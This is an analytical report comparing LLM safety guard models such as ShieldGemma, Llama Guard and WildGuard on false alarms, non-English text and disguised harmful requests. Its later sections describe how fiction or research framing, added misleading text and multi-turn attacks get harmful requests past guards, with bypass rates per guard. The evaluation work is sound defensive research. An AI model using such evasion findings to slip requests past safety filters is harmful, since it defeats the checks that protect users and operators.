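A guard that caught all 200 harmful XSTest prompts but wrongly flagged 50 of the 250 harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.89 despite blocking one harmless question in five. *PGuard* (2026), a paper by Alibaba researchers, presents a guard that reads a chatbot's internal signals and compares it with several others. In its tests, YuFeng-XGuard had the best F1 on XSTest prompts, 0.944 against WildGuard's 0.932, but it flagged 7.65% of the harmless prompts, while WildGuard flagged 1.07%.

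Papers also use the name XSTest for three different tasks. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), a paper on an Arabic and English filter, reports XSTest F1 scores of 0.61 for ShieldGemma 2B, 0.90 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.95 for WildGuard, and describes them as a measure of over-refusal. But its appendix shows that the guards judged 446 chatbot replies, and that the labels mark harmful replies. WildGuard's developers added these replies to XSTest, so the scores don't measure how often a guard blocks a harmless question.

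The scores do limit how many harmless replies each guard can have flagged. For a given F1, false alarms are highest when the guard catches every harmful item, so with $H$ harmful and $S$ harmless items

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \frac{2H}{S}\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right)$$

The table uses 78 harmful and 368 harmless replies.

| Guard | F1 on XSTest replies | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
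|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.61 | 27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.65 | 23% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.90 | 5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.95 | 2% |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard must have raised few false alarms on these replies. ShieldGemma 2B could have flagged 44% of the harmful replies with no false alarms, or all of them along with 27% of the harmless ones.

On the third task, spotting refusals, the GuardReasoner paper by Liu and colleagues reports 0.61 for ShieldGemma 2B and 0.64 for Llama Guard 3. A ShieldGemma score of "61 on XSTest" could therefore come from either paper, and the two papers' scores measure different things.

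### False-alarm rates on harmless prompts

*PGuard* gives false-alarm rates on four sets of prompts. OR-Bench is a larger test built for the same purpose as XSTest, Alpaca contains ordinary instructions, and WildChat contains real chatbot conversations.

| Prompts wrongly flagged, % | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 |
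| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| PGuard, variant with the lowest XSTest and OR-Bench average | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |

WildGuard blocks the smallest share of harmless requests on XSTest but nearly the largest on OR-Bench. YuFeng-XGuard blocks by far the smallest share on OR-Bench, but its rate on XSTest is seven times WildGuard's. Neither test alone is enough to tell which guard blocks fewer harmless requests. The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict as unsafe, which raises its rates.

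Alibaba also makes Qwen3Guard, but WildGuard ranks first of the five on both XSTest and WildChat. The published XSTest percentages fit a total of 1,491 items, about six times the 250 harmless prompts in the original, so the researchers may have included repeats or variants.

The gap between Alpaca and WildChat matters more to an operator. Every guard in the table flagged less than 1% of the Alpaca instructions and between 5% and 15% of the WildChat prompts. *PGuard* treats all of these prompts as harmless. If some WildChat users made harmful requests, some of the WildChat flags were correct.

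*HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on screening encrypted messages, reports that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.20%) and 11 of 805 AlpacaEval prompts (1.37%). The 95% interval for the OR-Bench rate is about 1.5% to 3.3%.

Llama Guard's 2.20% and WildGuard's 8.64% come from separate tests and aren't comparable. Both tests also included GradSafe, a method that detects harmful prompts from a chatbot's gradients. It flagged 0.20% of the OR-Bench prompts in *HE-Guardrail* and 5.93% in *PGuard*, about thirty times the share. Different chatbots, thresholds or selections of prompts could explain the gap.

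Newer guards have been tested on XSTest itself. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces Arbiter, a guard that writes out its reasoning, and reports a false-alarm rate of 4.80%, or 12 of the 250 harmless prompts. The paper doesn't give this rate for several rivals, but it can be calculated from their precision and recall. The version of RLShield built on Llama 3.1 has a precision of 0.953 and a recall of 0.910, which means it caught 182 of the 200 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. The same calculation gives 11.6% for an older version built on Llama 2.

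With so few prompts, the 95% interval for Arbiter's rate runs from 2.8% to 8.2%, which includes RLShield's lower rate. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which does similar reasoning without writing it out, and claims a lower rate than Arbiter's. Each XSTest prompt changes the rate by 0.4 points, so a small lead on that test could be due to a few prompts.

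Published F1 scores can only give an upper limit on how often a guard flags prompts in the harmless half of WildGuardTest. WildGuard's F1 of 0.889 on the prompts means a false-alarm rate of at most 21%, and Llama Guard 3's 0.762 means at most 53%. ShieldGemma 9B's 0.577 sets no limit, because a guard could reach that score even if it flagged every harmless prompt.

### Whether ShieldGemma's misses buy fewer false alarms

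Hu's *Safety-Flag* is the main source that directly reports a false-alarm rate for ShieldGemma 9B. Each rate in the table is an average over six test sets of about 100 harmless items each. The intervals were calculated for this report and treat those items as a single random sample of 600.

| Guard | False-alarm rate | 95% interval | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 2.5–5.6% | 50.2% |
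| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 3.4–6.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.6–16.0% | 10.9% |
| Aegis Guard 7B | 18.7% | 15.8–22.0% | 16.7% |

Hu does not give the guard models' false alarm rates separately for XSTest or the WildGuard prompts. Such rates would be imprecise, because 4 false alarms among 100 items are consistent with a true rate from 1.6% to 9.8%. The average can also hide large differences between sets. For example, Gemma 2, one of the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged 34% of harmless items on XSTest and 7% on ToxiChat.

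Wording matters too, at least for general-purpose models. Llama 3.1 flagged 97% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but only 33% after Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag".

In this test, ShieldGemma raised clearly fewer false alarms than WildGuard but missed almost five times as many harmful items. Compared with Llama Guard 3, it raised only about 6 fewer false alarms on 600 harmless items and missed about 94 more of the 600 harmful items.

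Under Hu's formula for weighing misses against false alarms, that exchange never makes ShieldGemma the best choice. If 7% of messages are harmful, ShieldGemma beats Llama Guard 3 only if a miss is less than 0.85 times as bad as a false alarm, but it beats running no guard only if a miss is more than 1.01 times as bad. No weight satisfies both conditions, and the same holds for any other share of harmful messages because both limits move in proportion. However, one fewer false alarm would have given ShieldGemma a narrow range of weights where it was the best choice.

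Other tests disagree about ShieldGemma's false alarms:

- On the web texts that Harsh and colleagues used, ShieldGemma 2B raised far fewer false alarms than WildGuard, and it caught more harm than Llama Guard 4 at about the same false-alarm rate.
- In TRACE, where ShieldGemma's false-alarm rate was higher than its miss rate, the 9B model's F1 on prompts implies a false-alarm rate of at least 41%, while WildGuard's implies at most 36%. ShieldGemma also missed more than WildGuard unless it flagged over 85% of the harmless prompts.
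- On human resources content in Poly-Guard, ShieldGemma 9B did worse than WildGuard on both kinds of error.

Kang and colleagues, who built Poly-Guard, conclude that guards in general have a "conservative bias", meaning that they let harmful content through to avoid false alarms. Google uses the word in the opposite sense when it warns that ShieldGemma may be "overly conservative", meaning that it may block harmless content.

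ShieldGemma's low false-alarm rate in Hu's test also depends on a high threshold. Fatehkia and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on their training data, which was 0.14 for the 2B model and 0.17 for the 9B model. They flagged a reply if any of the four harm scores passed it. At those settings, both sizes beat Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, with F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.75 against 0.70, but trailed it by 29 and 25 points on the XSTest replies.

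Extra false alarms lower F1 much more on the XSTest replies, which are mostly harmless, than on BeaverTails. The pattern therefore suggests that the lower threshold removed many of ShieldGemma's misses but added false alarms, though F1 scores alone can't confirm this.

At its default threshold, ShieldGemma 9B usually blocks fewer harmless messages than WildGuard but misses many more harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 blocks nearly as few harmless messages as ShieldGemma and catches more harmful ones. In TRACE and on some Poly-Guard content, ShieldGemma both blocks more harmless messages and misses more harmful ones than WildGuard.

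### What a small rate means on a busy service

A guard with a 2% false-alarm rate blocks 20,000 of every million harmless messages it screens. The table applies measured rates to the same number of messages.

| Guard and source of the rate | Rate | Harmless messages blocked per million |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard on Alpaca | 0.62% | 6,200 |
| Llama Guard on AlpacaEval | 1.37% | 13,700 |
| ShieldGemma 9B in *Safety-Flag* | 3.8% | 38,000 |
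| WildGuard on WildChat | 5.47% | 54,700 |
| Qwen3Guard on WildChat | 13.02% | 130,200 |

The rows come from different kinds of text, so they can't be used to rank the guards. WildGuard's estimated rate of blocking harmless requests varies almost ninefold with the traffic, so a test on the operator's own harmless messages is more useful than any published rate.

Rates from XSTest and OR-Bench don't apply directly to this calculation, because few ordinary messages contain alarming words. If 1% of the million harmless messages resembled OR-Bench prompts and the rest resembled Alpaca instructions, WildGuard would block 864 of the 10,000 alarming-sounding messages and about 6,140 of the 990,000 ordinary ones, so most of the messages it blocked would not sound dangerous.

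False alarms also add up over a conversation. At a false alarm rate of 2% per message, a user who sends ten harmless messages has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. But a guard that wrongly flags one message on a subject will probably flag others on it, so fewer users would be affected, but each would be blocked more often.

Checking replies instead of prompts usually reduces over-blocking. *PGuard* reports that WildGuard flagged 8.64% of harmless OR-Bench prompts but only 0.24% of the replies, probably because an answer makes clear what the question meant. But PolyGuard flagged more of the harmless replies on XSTest (21.75%) than of the prompts (3.82%). An operator who checks both will wrongly block any harmless exchange that either check flags. For WildGuard on WildChat, that gives a combined rate between 5.5% and 6.9%, depending on how much the two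 sets of errors overlap.

Another remedy is to recheck flagged replies. The Alibaba researchers screened every reply with their built-in guard and sent only the flagged ones to a slower guard that reasons before it decides. On Alpaca replies, this cut the share blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%, and the slower guard had to read only about one reply in 465. The second guard never receives the harmful replies that the first one lets through, so this arrangement can reduce false alarms but not misses.

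## Languages other than English

Nearly all the scores so far come from English text. Google built ShieldGemma for English only and generated its training data in English. The Allen Institute also built WildGuard for English only, and all its training examples are in English. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 for eight languages, which Krasnodębska and colleagues list as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The list leaves out Chinese, Arabic, Russian and Polish. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in several languages, also counts Llama Guard 4 as a multilingual guard.

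A guard model trained to detect harm only in English can still detect some harm in other languages, because its underlying language model was first trained on text in many languages. How much of this ability carries over varies widely between guards.

### German, French, Italian and Spanish

GuardBench, which ranked the two ShieldGemma models last on English prompts, also has more than 30,000 translated prompts in each of four other languages. The table compares F1 on the English prompts with mean F1 across the four translations, calculated from the leaderboard.

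| Model | English prompts | Mean of four translations | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.901 | 0.855 | 4.6 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.850 | 0.824 | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.825 | 0.774 | 5.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.828 | 0.738 | 8.9 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 0.816 | 0.719 | 9.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.774 | 0.716 | 5.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.772 | 0.713 | 5.9 |
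| MD-Judge v0.1 | 0.861 | 0.685 | 17.6 |

ShieldGemma 9B's score drops about as much as Llama Guard 3 8B's, so it stays 5 to 6 points behind. The first Llama Guard's score drops more, and its lead over ShieldGemma 9B shrinks from 4 points to almost nothing. Among all 15 models, ShieldGemma 9B rises from 14th to 12th, while MD-Judge falls from 6th to 14th.

The four non-English languages in GuardBench are all European, have plenty of text online, and are on Meta's list of languages that Llama Guard 3 supports, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the guards work in languages such as Arabic or Swahili.

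### What translation does to the labels

Most tests in other languages are machine-translated English tests. The testers keep the English labels, assuming that a harmful request is still harmful in translation, which is not always true. Fatehkia and colleagues asked three people to rate Google Translate's Arabic versions of more than 200 prompts and answers. The average rating was 4.49 out of 5, but in one case it had translated "euthanasia" as "medical abortion". The researchers chose Google Translate because language models often refuse to translate harmful text.

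Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) report a larger check in *PolyGuard: A Multilingual Safety Moderation Tool for 17 Languages*. For each of 16 languages, three speakers judged whether the English text and the translation of 50 items were each harmful. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority verdicts on the English and the translation had an alpha of 0.94. The three people judging any one text agreed much less, with an alpha of 0.46.

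Since about half the items were harmful, an alpha of 0.94 means translation changed roughly 3% of the labels. A guard that judged 80% of the English items correctly would then score about 78% on the translations. Most drops on GuardBench are bigger, so the guards themselves probably do worse on translated text. The 3% may be too low, though, because the same people judged both versions and could easily have repeated their first answer.

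Translation also carries over an English-speaking idea of harm. Fatehkia and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recommends frog meat. Most safety tests would pass this answer, but it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. They collected 1,008 questions of this kind and 1,448 answers, and raters scored 363 of the answers below 3 out of 5 for cultural fit. They report results on this set for their own guard but not for ShieldGemma, Llama Guard or WildGuard.

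### The 2024 test of multilingual toxicity

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first broad tests of guards outside English. It covered Llama Guard 2 and 3, MD-Judge and the defensive Aegis Guard, but not ShieldGemma or WildGuard. The team had not built any of the four guards, although most of its members released their own, MrGuard, the following year.

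Their suite has seven datasets. Four were already multilingual, including RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, and XSafety, in which every prompt is unsafe. The other three were the English test sets OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and Aegis, which the researchers translated into eight languages with Google Translate. They grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The high-resource group was Chinese, German and Russian, the medium group was Arabic, Korean and Indonesian, and the low group was Bengali and Swahili.

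Only Aegis Guard has F1 scores reported by group. The last column repeats the F1 of a guard that flags everything, calculated from the class balance of the English test sets.

| Test set | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.779 | 0.667 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.693 | 0.639 | 0.610 | 0.522 | 0.47 |
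| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.537 | 0.450 | 0.231 | 0.23 |

In Bengali and Swahili, Aegis Guard did no better on ToxicChat than a filter that blocks every message. Yang and colleagues found that the guard had a high false-alarm rate in low-resource languages, so it was probably flagging text it couldn't process well. This over-flagging raised its F1 on XSafety from 0.676 in English to 0.731 in the other languages, because XSafety has no harmless prompts and so doesn't penalize false alarms.

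MD-Judge's F1 on Aegis fell from 0.846 in English to 0.353 in translation. Flagging every prompt would have scored far higher, so MD-Judge seems to have missed most of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 was steadier, losing 4 to 5 points on most sets, but it started from lower scores, such as 0.494 on the English part of RTP-LX.

The harm policy could affect a guard model's score more than the language does. On the non-English part of RTP-LX, Llama Guard 2 scored 0.358 with its own list of categories and 0.518 with categories that fit the dataset. Switching from English to other languages had lowered its score by less than 5 points.

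### Polish and Chinese

Since then, most of the evidence has come from groups that were also presenting their own guard models. The makers of all four tests in the table released one.

| Test | Language | Made by researchers at | Their own guard | Guards from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute in their test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 languages | Carnegie Mellon University and others | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 2 and 3 |
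| PL-Guard | Polish | NASK, a Polish research institute | HerBERT-PL-Guard | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard |
| Libra-Test | Chinese | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Libra-Guard | Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma |
| FanarGuard's test sets | Arabic and English | Qatar Computing Research Institute | FanarGuard | Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard |

PL-Guard avoids the translation problem because its texts were written in Polish. Language models wrote them, Llama Guard drafted a label for each, and people then corrected the labels. Three annotators checked the first 100 items together and agreed closely, but they had all started from the same draft labels. After that, each worked alone. On the 900 test items, Krasnodębska and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.924 for PolyGuard, 0.840 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.766 for WildGuard. Using Llama Guard to draft the labels may have raised Llama Guard 3's score.

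Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.786 on an English translation of the same items, lower than on the Polish originals. The researchers hadn't checked the quality of the translation. They also translated replies from WildGuardTest from English into Polish, which isn't on Meta's list of supported languages. On these, the model scored 0.789 in English and 0.784 in Polish.

Libra-Test is harder for guard models. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, built it from 5,720 replies to harmful questions in Chinese. About half are translations of English benchmarks. The rest are replies on which two language models disagreed, and people labelled these by hand. ShieldGemma 9B averaged 44.0% accuracy and Llama Guard 3 averaged 39.6%, while the best version of Libra-Guard reached 86.8%.

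Two thirds of the replies are harmful, so a filter that passed everything would average 33% accuracy and one that blocked everything would average 67%. Both guards scored closer to the filter that passed everything. ShieldGemma had higher accuracy but a slightly lower F1 for harmful replies, 0.230 against 0.261, so it's unclear from this test which is better in Chinese. The replies were selected for disagreement, which also makes the scores lower than on ordinary Chinese text.

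Alibaba's Qwen team tested WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B in Chinese for its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a guard for 119 languages and dialects. On Chinese translations of ToxicChat and WildGuardTest prompts, the mean F1 was 0.738 for WildGuard, 0.585 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.560 for ShieldGemma 9B. The ranking was the same in English, where each guard scored 0.06 to 0.07 higher. All three scored only 0.13 to 0.20 on the team's own set of politically sensitive prompts, but that set reflects Alibaba's view of what is harmful.

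### Where the order changes

The Qwen team also compared the guards on RTP-LX and on the replies in PolyGuardPrompts. The averages in the table include English.

| F1 | RTP-LX prompts, English | RTP-LX prompts, 40 languages | PolyGuard replies, English | PolyGuard replies, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.939 | 0.439 | 0.745 | 0.635 |
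| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.697 | 0.658 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.376 | 0.417 | 0.664 | 0.534 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.761 | 0.614 | 0.539 | 0.504 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.758 | 0.554 | 0.513 | 0.468 |

WildGuard has the best English score on RTP-LX, but its average over 40 languages is lower than ShieldGemma's and Llama Guard 3's. Its F1 in Arabic is 0.173, against 0.509 for ShieldGemma 9B. On the PolyGuard replies, WildGuard still leads Llama Guard 3 in Chinese, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Russian, but not in Arabic or in the average of the eight languages not listed separately.

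RTP-LX is the only multilingual set on which ShieldGemma clearly beats Llama Guard. The subject may explain this more than the language does, since ShieldGemma also leads in English. Google's definitions cover harassment and profanity, while Llama Guard has no category for vulgar language. Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested Llama Guard 3 on toxic Thai tweets. It caught only 11.5% of them, even though Meta built it to support Thai. It caught only 40% of a set of toxic English texts.

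On PolyGuard's data, ShieldGemma scores well below Llama Guard 3. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 0.566 for the 9B ShieldGemma model on the English prompts and an average of 0.472 over all the languages, with Arabic lowest at 0.405. Kumar and colleagues had measured an average of 0.680 for Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts.

ShieldGemma's errors outside English are mostly missed harmful prompts. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces another rival guard, found that ShieldGemma 9B caught 34% of the harmful prompts in PolyGuard and 27% of those in RTP-LX. The reported precision and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless prompts in each set. A lower threshold might therefore catch more of the harmful prompts, but none of these tests tried one.

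Three groups of rival developers have measured ShieldGemma 9B on the PolyGuard replies, with F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.48. The score of 0.468 in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is probably copied from the Qwen team, since the paper's scores for the 9B and 27B models both match theirs exactly.

Fatehkia and colleagues tested guards on five sets of replies in English and in Arabic translation.

| Mean F1 over five sets | English | Arabic |
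|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| MD-Judge 7B | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.68 | 0.63 |

In Arabic, even the smallest ShieldGemma beats WildGuard, which leads it by 18 points in English. ShieldGemma's Arabic lead comes mostly from two of the five test sets. It wins by 23 points on BeaverTails and by 10 on SafeRLHF, but the two models are within 3 points of each other on the other three. Llama Guard 3 beats both models on four of the five sets, and on BeaverTails it trails only ShieldGemma.

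*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025), by the team that ran the 2024 test, found a similar shift between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on prompts from five multilingual sets. For a group of languages comprising English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, WildGuard scored higher on three of the five sets. For a second group, which on RTP-LX was French, Hindi and Swahili, Llama Guard 3 scored higher on all five, by margins from under 1 point to 24.

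*SEALGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard for Southeast Asian languages, reports that Llama Guard also does worse outside English. An 8-billion-parameter version caught 58.8% of unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in nine languages of the region.

The ranking of the three families changes outside English, mainly because WildGuard drops. It still leads in Chinese and the large European languages, but Llama Guard 3 beats it in Arabic, Polish and languages with less text online. ShieldGemma overtakes WildGuard in Arabic and on RTP-LX, but it trails Llama Guard 3 on GuardBench, PolyGuard's data and the Arabic test, so its low rank isn't specific to English test sets.

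Operators with users in many languages have better choices than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard or WildGuard. In the comparison published with *PGuard*, PolyGuard had the highest F1 on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, 0.869, and YuFeng-XGuard had the highest on the replies, 0.793. PolyGuard's developers trained it on translations of WildGuard's training data and built PolyGuardPrompts from translations of WildGuard's test set, so PolyGuard's lead probably overstates how well it would do on other text.

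## Harmful requests in disguise

People who want harmful help from a chatbot often disguise the request, for example by presenting it as fiction or research or by surrounding it with distracting text. A guard's low score on these adversarial prompts could mean that the disguise works or that the guard is weak in general. The most useful tests therefore score guards on both plain and disguised requests.

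### The two halves of WildGuardTest

Rao and colleagues divided WildGuardTest into direct and disguised requests, with harmless items in each group. The table gives F1 scores from their June 2024 tests, a month before Google released ShieldGemma.

| F1 | Prompts, plain | Prompts, disguised | Replies, plain | Replies, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.917 | 0.855 | 0.815 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.736 |
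| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.820 | 0.745 | 0.576 | 0.404 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.779 | 0.629 | 0.624 | 0.490 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.856 | 0.461 | 0.782 | 0.479 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.705 | 0.326 | 0.667 | 0.258 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.850 | 0.677 |

On prompts, both versions of Llama Guard lost almost 40 F1 points, while WildGuard lost 6. F1 depends on the share of harmful items, so a different share in the two halves could explain part of each drop. It is unlikely to explain such a large difference between guards that judged the same items.

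WildGuard also has a home advantage on the disguised half of this test set, because its training data includes more than 22,000 disguised prompts, about half of them harmless. When Rao and colleagues left the disguised examples out of training, WildGuard's F1 on disguised prompts fell from 0.855 to 0.771, which is below GPT-4's score but still 31 points above Llama Guard 2's. Training on disguised prompts therefore explains WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 but not most of its lead over Llama Guard 2.

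The gap also appears when the guards work as filters. Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard and other guards with the Tulu-2 chatbot. All the prompts were disguised, including the 250 harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
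| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

The defensive Aegis Guard stopped most of the harmful prompts but also blocked 40 of the 250 harmless ones, so the disguise itself may have triggered some of its blocks. Another version of the chatbot, which its developers had trained on disguised prompts from the same dataset, answered 2.3% of the harmful prompts without a filter.

### Poly-Guard's attacks

In the attack part of Poly-Guard, the policy-based benchmark, Kang and colleagues added misleading text to harmful items. They tested the five guards they considered most advanced, using only items that all five had flagged without the added text. The table shows the share of these items that each guard let through with the text added.

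| Guard | Average over 11 areas | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (GDPR) |
| Filter built on GPT-4o | 64.5% | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (GDPR) |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) |

The guards' scores on plain items did little to predict how well they would catch disguised ones. WildGuard caught 77.1% of the harmful plain finance texts and Granite Guardian 5B caught 74.3%. If the attack succeeded at the same rate on finance texts as on everything else each guard had caught, WildGuard would still catch about 74% of the disguised finance texts and Granite Guardian about 12%.

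The attack test has only harmful items, so a guard that flagged any text with a suspicious addition would also score well. WildGuard raised only one false alarm on 250 disguised harmless prompts in its developers' test, which suggests that it doesn't do this.

Kang and colleagues also report that guards are better at catching disguised requests when the harm is more severe. They base this on the EU AI Act items, comparing practices the law bans outright, such as subliminal manipulation, with less strictly regulated risks, such as bias in insurance. WildGuard let through almost none of the banned practices but noticeably more of the others, and the other guards showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that severe harms have a clearer meaning, so disguise is less likely to change a guard's verdict.

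This comparison covers only one law, and legal status is a rough measure of severity. WildGuard held up best in finance, which includes market manipulation, one of the less regulated risks on the AI Act list. A guard's familiarity with a subject may therefore matter as much as the severity of the harm.

### A high F1 with poor confidence

In their calibration study, Liu and colleagues tested guards on HarmBench prompts disguised by various attack methods. WildGuard had the best F1 of the six guards that judge prompts, at 0.928, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. The table also gives the ECE on plain HarmBench prompts, which are a different selection of requests.

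| ECE, % | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | Replies to disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 13.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.8 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 30.8 |

WildGuard's two scores are compatible because F1 depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, while ECE depends on how far the score is from the truth. HarmBench's requests are all harmful, so an F1 of 0.928 means that WildGuard caught about 87% of them. Suppose it gave 87 of 100 harmful prompts a harm score of 0.72 and the other 13 a score of 0.19. At a threshold of 0.5 it catches 87, for an F1 of 0.93. Its confidence is 0.72 in the 87 correct verdicts and 0.81 in the 13 wrong ones, so

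$$\text{ECE} = 0.87 \times |1 - 0.72| + 0.13 \times |0 - 0.81| = 0.244 + 0.105 = 0.349$$

Most of the error in this example comes from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. WildGuard's real scores must follow a similar pattern if Liu and colleagues used their published formula. When every item is harmful, ECE can't exceed the average distance between the harm score and 1, so WildGuard's average harm score on the disguised prompts was at most 0.65. Liu and colleagues also suggest that disguised prompts make guards uncertain rather than overconfident.

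A threshold that works on plain requests can therefore fail on disguised ones. In the example, an operator who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 to reduce false alarms would let all 100 harmful prompts through.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the length of the disguised prompts caused the errors. For all three Llama Guards, ECE was no higher in the group of longest prompts than in the group of shortest, so length doesn't explain the errors.

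### Checking the reply instead of the prompt

A disguise hides the purpose of a harmful request, but an answer that fulfills the request usually has to contain the harmful information. A guard model that reads the reply can therefore catch an exchange whose prompt looked innocent, and it doesn't need to flag a disguised request that the chatbot refused.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran the same guards on prompts and on replies for *SoK*, a systematic review of guards against disguised requests. They used nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, an open chatbot, and had GPT-4o judge whether each attack produced a fully harmful answer. They tested the first version of Llama Guard. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out an attack that adapts over several messages and defeated nearly every guard.

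| | Attacks that got past the guard | Attacks that succeeded overall | Succeeded overall, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 23.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard, prompts | 70.4% | 22.7% | 14.2% |
| Llama Guard, replies | 22.5% | 22.5% | 13.3% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 35.2% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| WildGuard, replies | 15.8% | 15.8% | 5.9% |
| GuardReasoner, prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| GuardReasoner, replies | 14.1% | 14.1% | 4.0% |

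The first column overstates how much better it is to check replies than prompts. For reply checks, the share of attacks that got past the guard always equals the share that succeeded overall, so attacks that the chatbot refused on its own count in favour of reply checks but not prompt checks. Llama Guard's 22.5% is barely lower than the 23.7% with no guard.

The overall success rates are a fairer comparison, and they differ little. WildGuard did slightly better on prompts, and Llama Guard did slightly better on replies. Reply checks helped WildGuard most where its prompt check was weak. On harmful requests in Bengali, its prompt check let 80% through and left the success rate at 4.4%, while its reply check lowered the rate to 3.5%, a difference of about three answers across 315 requests.

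As in the *PGuard* comparison, checking replies reduced WildGuard's false-alarm rate on OR-Bench, here from above 10% to below 5%. However, this adds more delay because the operator has to wait for the chatbot to finish its answer.

A guard's check of a reply also depends on the prompt, which the guard reads as context. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank reply, which can't be harmful, after 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardTest. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. The first two versions behaved similarly. Such guards may also judge a harmful reply too leniently when a disguised prompt looks safe, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that case.

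On WildGuardTest, WildGuard's F1 was 13 points lower on disguised items than on plain ones when it classified replies, and 6 points lower when it classified prompts. The rarity of harmful replies may explain part of the drop on replies. Newer versions of Llama Guard still score below WildGuard on replies. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, reports F1 scores on all of WildGuardTest's replies of 0.707 for Llama Guard 3, 0.667 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.756 for WildGuard.

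Attacks can also make a chatbot produce nonsense. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on training chatbots to resist attacks, reports that WildGuard classified 71% of garbled outputs as unsafe. Researchers who use WildGuard to count successful attacks will therefore get counts that are too high. The error matters less to chatbot operators, because blocking an unreadable reply does little harm.

### Whether ShieldGemma's rank changes

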